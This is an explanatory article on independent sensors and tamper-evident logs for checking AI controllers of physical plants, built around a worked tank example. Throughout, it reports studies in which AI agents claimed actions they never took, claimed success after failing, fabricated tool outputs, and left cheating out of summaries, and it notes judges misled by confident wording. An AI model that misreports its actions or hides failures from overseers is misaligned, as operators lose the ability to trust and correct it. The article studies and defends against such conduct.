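# Independent physical sensing and tamper-evident intervention logs for AI-controlled systems

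## The control loop and the place of an independent observer

Independent physical sensing means measuring equipment with instruments that the system running the equipment does not control. A tamper-evident intervention log records each time a person or a safety device refused, changed or replaced that system's commands, in a format that makes any later alteration detectable. Together they let the people responsible for a machine find out what happened to it without relying on the controller's own reports.

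Such a check becomes more necessary as AI systems take over the running of physical equipment. These systems read sensors, issue commands and tell operators what they have done, either as figures on a screen or in sentences. Operators who have no other source of information learn that a report was false only from its consequences, such as an overflowing tank or a spoiled batch. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents built on large language models (LLMs) change settings on a working air-handling plant, and in at least four of 14 live runs the agents reported changes they had never made.

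Engineers call the physical equipment or process the *plant*, and the system that reads its sensors and issues its commands the *controller*. A *report* is anything the controller states about the plant or about its own actions. The *observer* is a separate system that measures the plant and checks those reports. (Control theorists use the same word for an algorithm that estimates a plant's state from its readings, which is a different thing.)

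### The feedback loop

Almost all automatic control uses a loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its parts in a 2023 guide to securing operational technology, the computing that runs physical processes. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller uses the reading and a target, called the set point, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor then measures it again. A single device can do all of this, as a float valve in a cistern does with one lever.

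Three symbols describe the loop. The state of the plant, *x*, is what is physically the case at a given moment: levels, temperatures, the true positions of valves. The readings, *y*, are what the sensors deliver. The commands, *u*, are what the controller sends out. One turn of the loop then takes three steps:

- *y(t) = g(x(t)) + e(t)*. The sensors turn the state into readings, with some error *e*.
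- *u(t) = c(y(t), set point)*. The controller turns the readings into commands.
- *x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))*. The commands, together with disturbances *w* such as a change in the weather or the raw material, produce the next state.

The controller has access to *x* only through *y*. If a sensor drifts, the controller keeps correcting for a condition that does not exist, and a loop with only that sensor may give no sign of the error. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* describes a simulated sawmill at the Swedish research institute RISE in which a moisture sensor gradually went wrong and none of the AI agents tested identified the fault. Commands can also fail to take effect. If a valve sticks, for example, the flow stays as it was.

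The report does not appear in any of the three equations. The controller sends it to the operators, and unless someone acts on it, its contents do not affect the loop. A controller could therefore let a room overheat while reporting that the temperature is on target. With conventional equipment this rarely matters much, because the operator's display shows *y* and *u* more or less directly, and a wrong display usually means a faulty sensor or screen. A language model writes its report as text, and unless its designers add a check, nothing ensures that the text matches either *y* or *u*.

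Loops can also be nested, with the output of an outer loop becoming the set point of an inner one. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. An AI system often works in the outer loop, where its command is a new set point and a conventional controller moves the machinery. Joo and Kim's plant, which dries air for a test chamber, was arranged this way. In the eight runs where the agent had to raise the dew point of the air, the plant reached the target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Chamber temperature took about an hour in the four runs that reached their band. An observer can immediately check a claim that the set point has changed, which is about *u*, but a claim that the room is at its target is about *x* and may not become true until an hour later, if at all.

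### A tank as the working example

A simple plant makes these distinctions easier to follow. A tank has a cross-section of 10 m². Liquid flows in through a valve that an AI system controls, at 0.5 m³ a minute, and flows out at 0.4 m³ a minute. The level therefore changes each minute by

(inflow − outflow) / area = (0.5 − 0.4) / 10 = 0.01 m,

a rise of 1 cm. The AI has its own level gauge and a position sensor on the valve, and it reports both the level and the valve position to the operators. A second level gauge belongs to the observer, and the AI can neither read it nor adjust it.

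Suppose the operators ask for a steady level of 2 m. The AI reports that it has throttled the inlet to match the outflow and that the level is holding at 2.00 m, but the valve has not moved. An accurate second gauge shows 2.10 m after ten minutes and 2.60 m after an hour, while the AI still reports 2.00 m. The operators now know that the two readings cannot both be right, but not yet which is wrong, since the second gauge could also be faulty.

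The example also shows how little an observer can establish with one extra instrument. A rise of 1 cm a minute means only that inflow exceeds outflow by 0.1 m³ a minute. The level would rise at the same rate whether the inlet was stuck at 0.5 m³ a minute with the outlet running at 0.4, or the inlet was correctly throttled to 0.4 with the outlet partly blocked at 0.3. The observer can use the gauge to disprove a claim that the level is steady, but would need some measurement of the flows to disprove a claim that the valve has moved.

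### What an observer may do

An observer has four possible jobs: to measure, to compare, to record and to intervene.

To measure the plant, the observer needs a path from it that bypasses the controller. In the tank, the second gauge provides this path. To compare, the observer also needs the AI's timestamped reports, so that it can check the level reported for 14:10 against its own reading at 14:10. To record, it must keep the reports, the measurements, the disagreements between them and any overrides. To intervene, it needs a connection to the actuators or to the commands sent to them, so that it can block a command or close the inlet itself.

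Intervention differs from measuring, comparing and recording because it changes the plant. If the second gauge fails, an observer limited to those three functions gives the operators a false alarm, but one that can also close the inlet may stop production for no reason. In some plants a sudden stop is itself dangerous. Whether to have an observer is a separate question from when it should be able to intervene.

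Many useful designs do only some of this work. The simplest is a dial gauge that a staff member compares with the AI's figures by eye. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, similarly advises plant owners to train staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses.

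The safety layer that Joo and Kim placed between their agents and the plant had a different set of jobs: it intervened and recorded, but its only measurement was to read back each new set point. Every command had to pass through the layer, which checked in turn whether the agent had permission to change that set point, whether the value was in the allowed range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step was too large or came too soon after the last one. It then wrote the new value, read it back and recorded the command. It refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, mostly because the agent had named a set point outside its permission for that run. The read-back confirms that a new set point has reached the control system but does not show whether the air has become drier.

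### Two older practices

Industry has long had separate systems that intervene, and transport has long had separate systems that record. The independent observer borrows from both.

The first is the safety instrumented system, common in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. It consists of one or more safety functions, each of which NIST describes as having sensors, a logic solver that evaluates their signals, and final elements such as shut-off valves. When a measured value crosses a limit that engineers have set in advance, the safety function brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers call this a *trip*. The basic process control system steers the process, and plants often keep the two systems apart so that a failure of one does not disable the other. Traditionally they were completely separate, with no data link. Some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine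 them in a single device, though they must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511. It is harder to decide how much separation is enough when the controller is an AI system.

In the tank, a safety instrumented system might be a float switch at 2.5 m that closes a second valve on the inlet. If the level rises 1 cm a minute from 2 m, the switch acts after 50 minutes. Its great strength is that it acts regardless of what the AI reports. But because it does not use those reports, it does nothing during the 50 minutes, even though every report in that time is false. A safety instrumented system only compares the state of the plant with a limit, so a controller that misreports while keeping the plant within its limits will never trigger it.

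The second practice is the accident recorder. Airliners carry a flight data recorder in a casing built to survive a crash, which stores values such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and a companion device records cockpit sound. Investigators read both after an accident. A recorder cannot act, and most of its data come from the aircraft's own sensors, so it preserves the readings without checking them. It is useful because the account survives and the people whose conduct is in question do not write it afterwards.

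An observer for an AI controller has separate sensors and sometimes the power to trip the process, as a safety instrumented system does, and it keeps a protected history, as a recorder does. Neither of those systems is designed to continuously compare the controller's reports with a separate instrument's measurements, but only that comparison reveals a false report that stays within the safety limits.

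### Where AI systems now act on plants

Engineers commonly describe industrial control using the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from devices touching the process at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table shows the uses of AI that CISA and its partner agencies list for each level, along with the corresponding part of the tank example.

| Level | What belongs there | AI uses the agencies list | In the tank example |
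|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | The inlet valve and the level gauges |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that drive actuators | Small predictive models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state | The unit that moves the valve |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control systems, operator displays | Early warning of equipment faults | The set point and the operators' screen |
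| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | The archive of past levels |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow and data analysis, including LLMs and agents | Planning of deliveries to the tank |

In December 2025 the agencies wrote that predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where LLMs might work on data exported from the plant. They advised owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and wrote that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

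By then, AI had directly controlled some systems for several years using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, usually on a simulator. The best-documented case is a distillation tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company trained the AI on a simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering them by hand. In early 2022 the AI ran the process for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has been in routine use for more than four years. It works within fixed limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off. The AI performs control functions at levels 1 and 2.

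Yokogawa (2025), the automation company that supplied the ENEOS system, announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal through a link to the existing control system that keeps its safety functions active. The company reported early reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the use of steam and amine (the absorbing chemical), with a detailed evaluation still under way. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article, so the performance figures in both cases come from interested parties. The claim that the systems set control outputs themselves is easier to accept, since both accounts describe the arrangement in some detail. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026* (2026) describes refinery agents that work one level higher, issuing new set points every few minutes.

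Many industrial AI systems still only advise operators. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses models in live operations at Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, although the company is developing automatic transfer to the control system. Borouge and Honeywell went further by testing autonomous operation in live production at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi, but WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept and its efficiency gains as potential. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that in October 2026 the three companies announced agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective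 actions". An observer has much more to check when an agent initiates actions than when it only recommends them.

LLM agents are the most recent addition, and most of them do not act directly on the process. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes their current work as coordination, such as routing a repair to the right technician, and reports that use in production remains limited. The agencies place LLMs at levels 4 and 5, but some agents now work at lower levels. Joo and Kim's agents worked at level 2, changing set points on a plant that several research groups use daily, and brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), agents wrote and revised the control software for a physical sorting system. That code takes effect at level 1, and the reports that need checking include the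 agents' statements about what they had verified.

The level at which an AI system acts affects what an observer has to measure. When a reinforcement-learning controller sets a valve, only the valve and the process are below it, and a gauge on each provides much of what an observer needs. When an LLM agent changes a set point, there is also a conventional controller between the agent and the valve. If the expected result does not appear, a single gauge on the tank cannot show whether the agent never sent the command, a safety layer refused it, the PLC limited it, or the valve stuck.

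## How an AI controller's report can differ from what happened

The tank's operators have a report of 2.00 m, but a second gauge shows 2.10 m. Even if they know the second gauge is right, they do not know why the report is wrong. There are at least five possible causes, and they call for different responses: a new gauge, a change to the AI's software, work on the valve, or taking the AI off the plant.

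### Five ways to a false report

A controller can honestly report a faulty reading, whether or not it uses AI. Suppose the AI's own gauge jams at 2.00 m. At 14:10 the AI reads the gauge, leaves the valve alone because the reading doesn't call for a change, and reports 2.00 m. The report matches the reading *y*, but *y* no longer matches the state *x*.

An AI controller can report a value without taking a reading, and on the operators' screen the report looks the same as one based on a reading. For example, the AI's gauge works and would show 2.10 m, but the AI has not queried it since 14:00 and reports 2.00 m because the operators asked for that level. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a booking agent that clicked a Pay button and then claimed to see a payment confirmation dialog that did not appear in its browser tool's output. After another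 click, it claimed to see the reservation details while the browser still showed the payment page.

The AI may also claim an action that was never carried out, which misreports the command *u* instead of the level. For example, it reports that it has throttled the inlet when it sent no command, or when it sent one that the PLC refused with an error message. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, treats a failed action and a later claim that it succeeded as separate faults. In a plant, the false claim may be dangerous even if the refusal is harmless. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of agents misrepresenting their actions, 10.3 percent of the reports it classifies. Because this is a share of complaints, it does not show how often agents misreport.

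The AI can also send the right command and not get the right result, because the message is lost, the PLC limits the command or the valve sticks. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that operate devices, warns that a device may acknowledge a command that has no effect, or that a command may time out after the action has succeeded. Such a timeout can do real harm in the tank. Suppose the AI tells the valve to cut the inflow by 0.1 m³ a minute, receives no answer and sends the command again. If both commands took effect, the inflow is now 0.3 m³ a minute instead of the intended 0.4, and the level falls by 1 cm a minute while the AI reports a single correction.

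A deliberate falsehood requires that the AI had information contradicting its claim and made the claim in order to mislead. In the tank example, the AI reads 2.10 m on a working gauge but reports 2.00 m so that the operators will not step in.

### What the observer can tell apart

The second gauge shows 2.10 m in all five cases, so to narrow them down the observer also needs the readings the AI received, the commands it sent and the replies to them. The table shows what those records would contain at 14:10.

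| Case | Claim in the report | Readings the AI received | Commands the AI sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of a bad reading | Level is 2.00 m | 2.00 m, from a jammed gauge | None needed |
| Claim with no reading behind it | Level is 2.00 m | None since 14:00 | Not relevant |
| Claimed action never carried out | Inlet is throttled | Not relevant | None, or one that the PLC refused |
| Command lost on the way | Inlet is throttled | Not relevant | Sent, and perhaps acknowledged |
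| Deliberate falsehood | Level is 2.00 m | 2.10 m | Not relevant |

These records let an observer distinguish a jammed gauge from one that nobody read, and a stuck valve from a command that nobody sent. They are much less helpful for identifying deliberate falsehood, because they show a mismatch but not the motive behind it. An AI that carelessly copies an old figure from earlier in a long conversation leaves the same records as one that does so to mislead. A deceptive AI could also produce any of the other patterns. For instance, it could avoid reporting a gauge's reading by never querying the gauge.

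A rising level needs the same response whatever caused the false report, so the AI's motive hardly matters for the next ten minutes. It becomes important when the operators decide whether the AI can keep running the tank and whether to expect it to work around the observer.

A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the closing reports of AI coding agents with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But an observer that checks only the claims in a report will not check the actions it leaves out. For example, if the AI reports the level correctly but omits that it has switched off an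 alarm, the operators will learn of the change only from a record of its commands.

### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Most of the evidence on false reports comes from software tasks. Joo and Kim's study is valuable because their agents ran real equipment, the air-drying plant described earlier. In addition to the eight dew-point runs, the study included six runs in which the agent had to raise the test chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C. A program gave the agent its goal and prompted it every ten minutes to continue. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, did both tasks, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol did only the dew-point task. Every set-point change during the runs went through the safety layer, so the researchers could compare the agents' reports with a complete log of changes.

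In at least four runs, agents reported set-point changes they had not made. In the most striking, a temperature run, Joo and Kim found no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, yet the agent reported five changes in that time. For four of them, it also gave values it claimed to have read back afterwards. Twice the agent saw that the set point had not moved and attributed this to the plant, as if the plant had lost a command that the agent had never issued. An operator who believed this would have sent a technician to look for a fault in working equipment.

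A thermometer in the chamber would have been a poor check on those five claims, because raising the supply-air set point by one degree warms this chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. The chamber missed its target band in that run, but other users' experiments had left it warmer than its equilibrium temperature at the start, so it might have missed the band even with the right commands.

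Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims had any support. Two AI judges, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, compared the claims in each turn with the evidence available in that turn: the prompt and the output of any tools the agent had called. The results differed sharply between the models:

- With GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 percent of the claims in a run lacked support. Many were statements about the plant in turns where the agent had called no tool.
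- With gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant in every turn, the share was between 4 and 19 percent.

The method has several weaknesses. The researchers set the scoring rule while the runs were under way, and gpt-5.6-sol judged both its own runs and its competitor's. There was also a second judge, and the two judges' shares for whole runs had a correlation of 0.98, which is some reassurance. They agreed less well on single turns, with a kappa of 0.69 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), just below the researchers' registered threshold of 0.7. The two models also faced different mixes of tasks. The figures are good evidence that unsupported claims were common with GLM-5.2, but weaker evidence of how much the two models differ.

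In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the program included current readings in every prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without calling a tool. Even so, 31 to 38 percent of the agent's claims in these runs were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in similar runs. The two runs were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

An unsupported claim can still be true. If the AI says that the tank is at 2.00 m without checking, and the level happens to be 2.00 m, an observer's gauge will confirm the claim. A report can also be fully supported by a gauge reading but wrong because the gauge is jammed. Joo and Kim's percentages therefore describe how the agents arrived at their claims, and an observer that compares reports with measurements would get a different number.

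### How often agents claim success after failing

Much more data exists for office-style software, where a program can check the final state of a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The paper uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed an action but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. For example, the agent may say it has processed a refund that does not appear in the database.

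The agents failed in 1,730 of the conversations. Of these failures, 616 were false successes, or about 6 percent of all conversations. False successes made up 45 percent of the failures in the airline tasks and 48 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, while in telecom the simulated customer could also check the state of the system.

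The telecom figure does not prove that a second observer keeps an agent honest, and Advani does not claim that it does. Telecom was the only domain with a customer who could check the agent's claims, and it contributed only 15 false successes, so any other difference between the domains could explain the gap. One such difference might be the labelling. A program sorted the failures by phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully" or "has been" followed by a verb, and those phrases may suit refunds better than troubleshooting a phone. (Human labels agreed with the program's on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.) If the customer's checking did matter, the agent might have made fewer false claims, or the customer might have contradicted them before the conversation ended. The distinction matters to a plant owner because only the first would mean that an observer changes what the AI reports.

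A second data set, AppWorld, avoids the problem with phrases because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. The agents work in a collection of simulated personal apps. In 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent wrote either word, it wrote "success". This figure excludes two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were also old, with GPT-4o among the newest. In the customer-service data, which covers more recent models, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Those models are also several releases behind now, so the figures should not serve as estimates for current ones.

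### Asking another AI to read the transcript

An observer needs instruments, wiring and maintenance. It would be cheaper to have a second AI read the controller's transcript and decide whether the job was done. Advani tested this with five AI judges and several kinds of prompt. He measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, where the judges had to separate false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as a sign of success, and on AppWorld they seemed to treat a long series of actions the same way.

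Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on labelled examples, and it scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the same two problems. If reviewers could check only a tenth of the customer-service conversations, they would see 72 percent of the false successes using the classifier's selection and 13 percent using the best judge's. But half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and like the judges, it relies on patterns in the transcript. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20 to 25 percent of both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts flipped.

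Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same leniency in a model they used to match claims with logged actions. The model accepted 67 percent of 99 sampled claims, while a human coder with the same logs accepted 36 percent. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", although the log showed that the agent had searched through the test files and never run them.

All of these judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. A careful reader can see from the log that a test run is missing. The limit on what even a perfect reader could learn from the log is a harder problem.

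### Why the controller's own record is not enough

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that calibrate detectors and process their data at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays) at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. The agents request each computation by writing a line of text, which passes through the laboratory's gateway to the analysis software. The gateway can drop a request without any notice. When that happened, models sometimes described results anyway. When asked to compare two calibrations, they produced a table of detector geometry, the sizes of the output files and a statement that the checksums matched, although the commands had never run and the files did not exist. The paper does not report how often this happened.

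The team's remedy was a check in ordinary code, which does not depend on any model's judgment. If an agent's response contains a request and no tool has run in that turn, the software withholds the answer and makes the agent try again. After repeated failures, it tells the user that nothing was executed. This is a good defence against fabricated results, but Tripathi and colleagues point out that a tool can run and still return a wrong result. In a later stage of their analysis, for example, a fitting program can report success while returning a value close to its starting value.

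The same problem can occur with the tank. Suppose the AI sends the command to throttle the inlet to 0.4 m³ a minute and the PLC acknowledges it, but the valve sticks. A check like the one at Argonne would accept the report because the command and the reply are both real, even though the level would still be rising by 1 cm a minute.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a better reader could close this gap. They had an AI agent repeatedly edit a website to increase visitor sign-ups. A separate simulator, on a network the agent could not reach, calculated the sign-ups from the features of each new version. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups had stayed level or fallen in 56 percent of them.

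The researchers then compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. When they relied on the agent's own claim, they kept every change, and sign-ups fell from an average peak of 95 to 77. A stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past decisions did better, but 44 percent of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a redesigned banner as a clean change that would help visitors, and sign-ups fell by 23. The third method kept a change only if the simulator showed a gain, so it could not accept a loss, and it ended with an average of 113 sign-ups.

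On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as the presence of an email field. The same judge accepted no useless changes on this task. Its errors on the first task therefore came from missing information, not careless reading. Similarly, a trustworthy log can show whether the plant's AI wrote a new set point, but checking whether the tank level is steady requires measuring it.

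Park and Choi call their experiment a pilot. It used only one agent model, simulated visitors, and three repetitions of six cycles for each method. A plant's log should also be easier to check than a website's, because the plant's physics is better known than the tastes of visitors. A judge that finds an inflow of 0.5 and an outflow of 0.4 m³ a minute in the log can work out that the tank is filling, but only if the log contains the true flows. With the valve stuck, a log of commands shows an inflow of 0.4, and the judge will calculate that the level is steady even though the tank is filling.

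### Evidence of deliberate misreporting

None of the results so far requires an intention to deceive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its closing report resembled the plan instead of the work. That alone could produce many false claims. For example, an agent that planned to throttle the inlet and then got sidetracked might still report the throttling. The two researchers write that their data do not show intent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which models made public promises and then broke them. For most models, the written reasoning behind most of the broken promises showed little sign that the model recognised what it was doing.

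*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for false reports more directly. It gave nine models everyday app tasks under some form of pressure, such as an order from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. An AI judge with access to the record of each run decided whether the agent's report had materially misled the user. The rate of misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 15.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 1.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

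In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool outputs and return numbers for parcels it had failed to send back. Both agents had contradicting evidence available when they wrote their reports, which is the first of the two conditions for a deliberate falsehood. The study does not address the second, and Zhang and colleagues state that they judge what agents report, not what they intend. The judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested.

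An AI's written reasoning can help show whether it left something out of a report on purpose. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that would run in place of the software module an agent meant to load. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a security risk at some point in 46 of those trials, but mentioned the problem in their final reports in only 13. One agent reported that the file had never run, although an independent log had recorded 19 executions. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently left cheating out of its summaries for users while describing it as cheating in its own reasoning. Of these findings, this is the closest to deliberate concealment.

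*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can predict, well before the model acts, whether it will behave honestly or deceptively, and that altering this activity makes honest behaviour more likely. This suggests that some false reports begin before the model words its final sentence. However, an early internal signal does not establish that the model had a purpose, and an observer outside the AI has no access to the signal.

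In these studies' software tests, some 2026 models wrote false or incomplete reports despite having contrary evidence, sometimes after acknowledging the problem in their reasoning. None of the tests involved physical equipment, and Joo and Kim's results leave open whether the misreporting was intentional. Anthropic's monitoring of its own Mythos 5.1 model found no long-running strategic deception. However, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that asked it to assert things it knew to be false. A false report in a plant could therefore also originate with the people who configure the AI.

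An AI's motives may become harder to establish even as its behaviour improves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra more often suspected it was being tested. Transformer quotes Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour in such tests are therefore not substantial evidence either way.

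## What counts as ground truth

An observer needs something to compare a report with before calling it false. The *ground truth* is the physical state or event that a report describes. If the AI reports that the tank stood at 2.00 m at 14:10, the ground truth is the height of the liquid then. If it reports that it closed the inlet at 14:05, the ground truth is what the valve did then. Ground truth is *x* in the symbols of the control loop, and nobody has direct access to it, so the AI, the operators and the observer all work from readings.

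Many engineers and AI researchers use "ground truth" more loosely, to mean whichever reading they trust most. In machine learning it often means the labels that researchers use to score a model, even though people or other models produced those labels and sometimes got them wrong. This loose usage makes it easy to forget that the trusted reading needs checking too.

### From the liquid to the screen

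Most level gauges measure something other than level. A common type sits on the floor of the tank and measures pressure, which increases with depth:

depth = pressure / (density × gravity).

Inside the gauge, a transducer turns the pressure into an electrical signal. In industry, this signal is commonly a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). If the gauge covers 0 to 5 m, an empty tank gives 4 mA and a level of 2.10 m gives 4 + 16 × (2.10 / 5) = 10.72 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a cut wire, which carries no current, does not look like an empty tank. A converter then turns the current into a number, software scales the number to metres and smooths ripples, and a screen displays the result.

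An error can enter at any of these steps. Suppose the tank has been filling at 1 cm a minute for an hour and the level is now 2.10 m. Each fault in the table would by itself make the screen show 2.00 m.

| Step | What should happen | A fault that turns 2.10 m into 2.00 m |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Pressure at the floor corresponds to depth | The liquid is 5 percent lighter than the software assumes |
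| Mounting | The gauge stays on the floor | The gauge slips 10 cm up the wall |
| Transducer | Pressure produces the right current | The sensing element drifts by the equivalent of 10 cm |
| Signal | The wire carries the current unchanged | Damp in a junction box lets 0.32 mA leak away |
| Conversion | Software scales the current to the gauge's range | A technician fits a gauge with a range of 5.25 m, and the software still assumes 5 m |
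| Filtering | A short average removes ripples | The average covers 20 minutes, so it lags a rising level by 10 |
| Display | The screen shows the latest value | The screen froze ten minutes ago |

The faults look identical at this moment but would differ at other times. With a steady level of 4.20 m, the slipped gauge would still read 10 cm low, the lighter liquid would make the reading 21 cm low, and the slow average would be correct. A technician can therefore narrow down the cause by comparing the gauge with a known level at several heights.

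### Calibration and uncertainty

Calibration is that comparison done systematically. A technician checks the instrument against a more reliable reference and works out a correction. In the tank, the reference might be a measuring rod. If the gauge reads 1.03 m when the rod shows 1.00 m, and 3.05 m when the rod shows 3.00 m, then

reading = 0.02 + 1.01 × level,

and a reading of 2.04 m means a level of (2.04 − 0.02) / 1.01 = 2.00 m.

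The correction works only while conditions stay the same. If the gauge slips the next day, the software will keep correcting for the old error. The rod can also be wrong, for instance if it rests on sediment.

Even after a good calibration, a reading has some measurement uncertainty, which engineers express as a range that probably contains the true value. Suppose the typical error is 1 cm from the rod, 2 cm from changes in density as the liquid warms and cools, and 1 cm from ripples. If the three errors are unrelated, they combine as √(1² + 2² + 1²), or about 2.4 cm. Doubling this gives a range of about 5 cm either way, which contains the true level roughly 95 percent of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. A gauge reading of 2.10 m is then strong evidence against the AI's report of 2.00 m, but a reading of 2.03 m is not. If the tank is filling at 1 cm a minute, the observer will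 usually need at least five minutes to refute a false claim that the level is steady.

Averaging a hundred readings almost removes the error from ripples but leaves the density error unchanged, because the density error affects every reading in the same way.

### The dispute over raw signals

Every step after the transducer can add an error, so one remedy is to collect the signal before those steps. Joe Weiss, an engineer and consultant, has long campaigned for this. Weiss (2022), in *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring*, calls the raw 4–20 mA signals "ground truth" and recommends gathering them on a separate network before anything converts them into data packets. Malware on the plant's main network then cannot change the observer's copy. He describes a project at a large industrial site where the raw signals showed that more than half of the sensors were inoperable or out of calibration.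 The operators' displays had shown none of this, and Weiss estimates that the bad readings and faulty pumps reduced the site's net productivity by about 3 percent.

This argument supports tapping the signals but gives little reason to call them ground truth. If more than half of the sensors were faulty, their raw signals did not match the physical state either. Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), a later column by Weiss, gives similar cases from nuclear plants. Cracks in pump shafts went undetected because the plants had the wrong type of vibration sensor, and a manufacturing flaw caused undetectable failures in safety sensors. For the tank, a tap on the wire would bypass faults in conversion, filtering and display, but it would still record errors caused by a lighter liquid, a slipped gauge or a drifting transducer.

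This objection does not apply to Weiss's second point, which is that displays often filter out rapid signal fluctuations that can show a sensor or pump is failing. An observer with the raw signal can therefore sometimes tell that a reading is untrustworthy, even without knowing the correct value.

Dale Peterson, who writes on the security of industrial control systems, agrees that sensors are essential and that almost none of them can prove where their data come from. But he would secure the PLC before the sensors, because a compromised PLC can falsify the readings of every sensor connected to it and send rogue commands, while a compromised sensor can falsify only its own reading. He also considers a second network too expensive for most sensors. And an intruder who can reach the wiring next to a sensor could feed the same false signal to both networks.

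Peterson prefers to check each reading against the value expected from the rest of the process, as he explains on the page of his Unsolicited Response Podcast (2021). His example is Digital Ghost, GE's simulation of a gas turbine and its controls, which identified sensor values that were inconsistent with the other sensors and calculated what they should have been. This approach catches bad data whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Peterson was also interested in monitoring a small share of sensors separately, perhaps 5 percent. In a reply for Control Global, Weiss accepted that network monitoring is the larger market, but pointed out that the managers responsible for sensors generally have no part in a plant's security programme.

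The two are arguing mainly about outside attackers, but securing a PLC against intruders does not check the statements of an AI that is authorised to use it. A tap between the sensor and the AI does, because the AI cannot alter the copy, although the tap does not help if the sensor itself is wrong. Using an AI controller therefore strengthens Weiss's case for a separate path, at least for the few sensors that matter most.

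### The gauges at Taum Sauk

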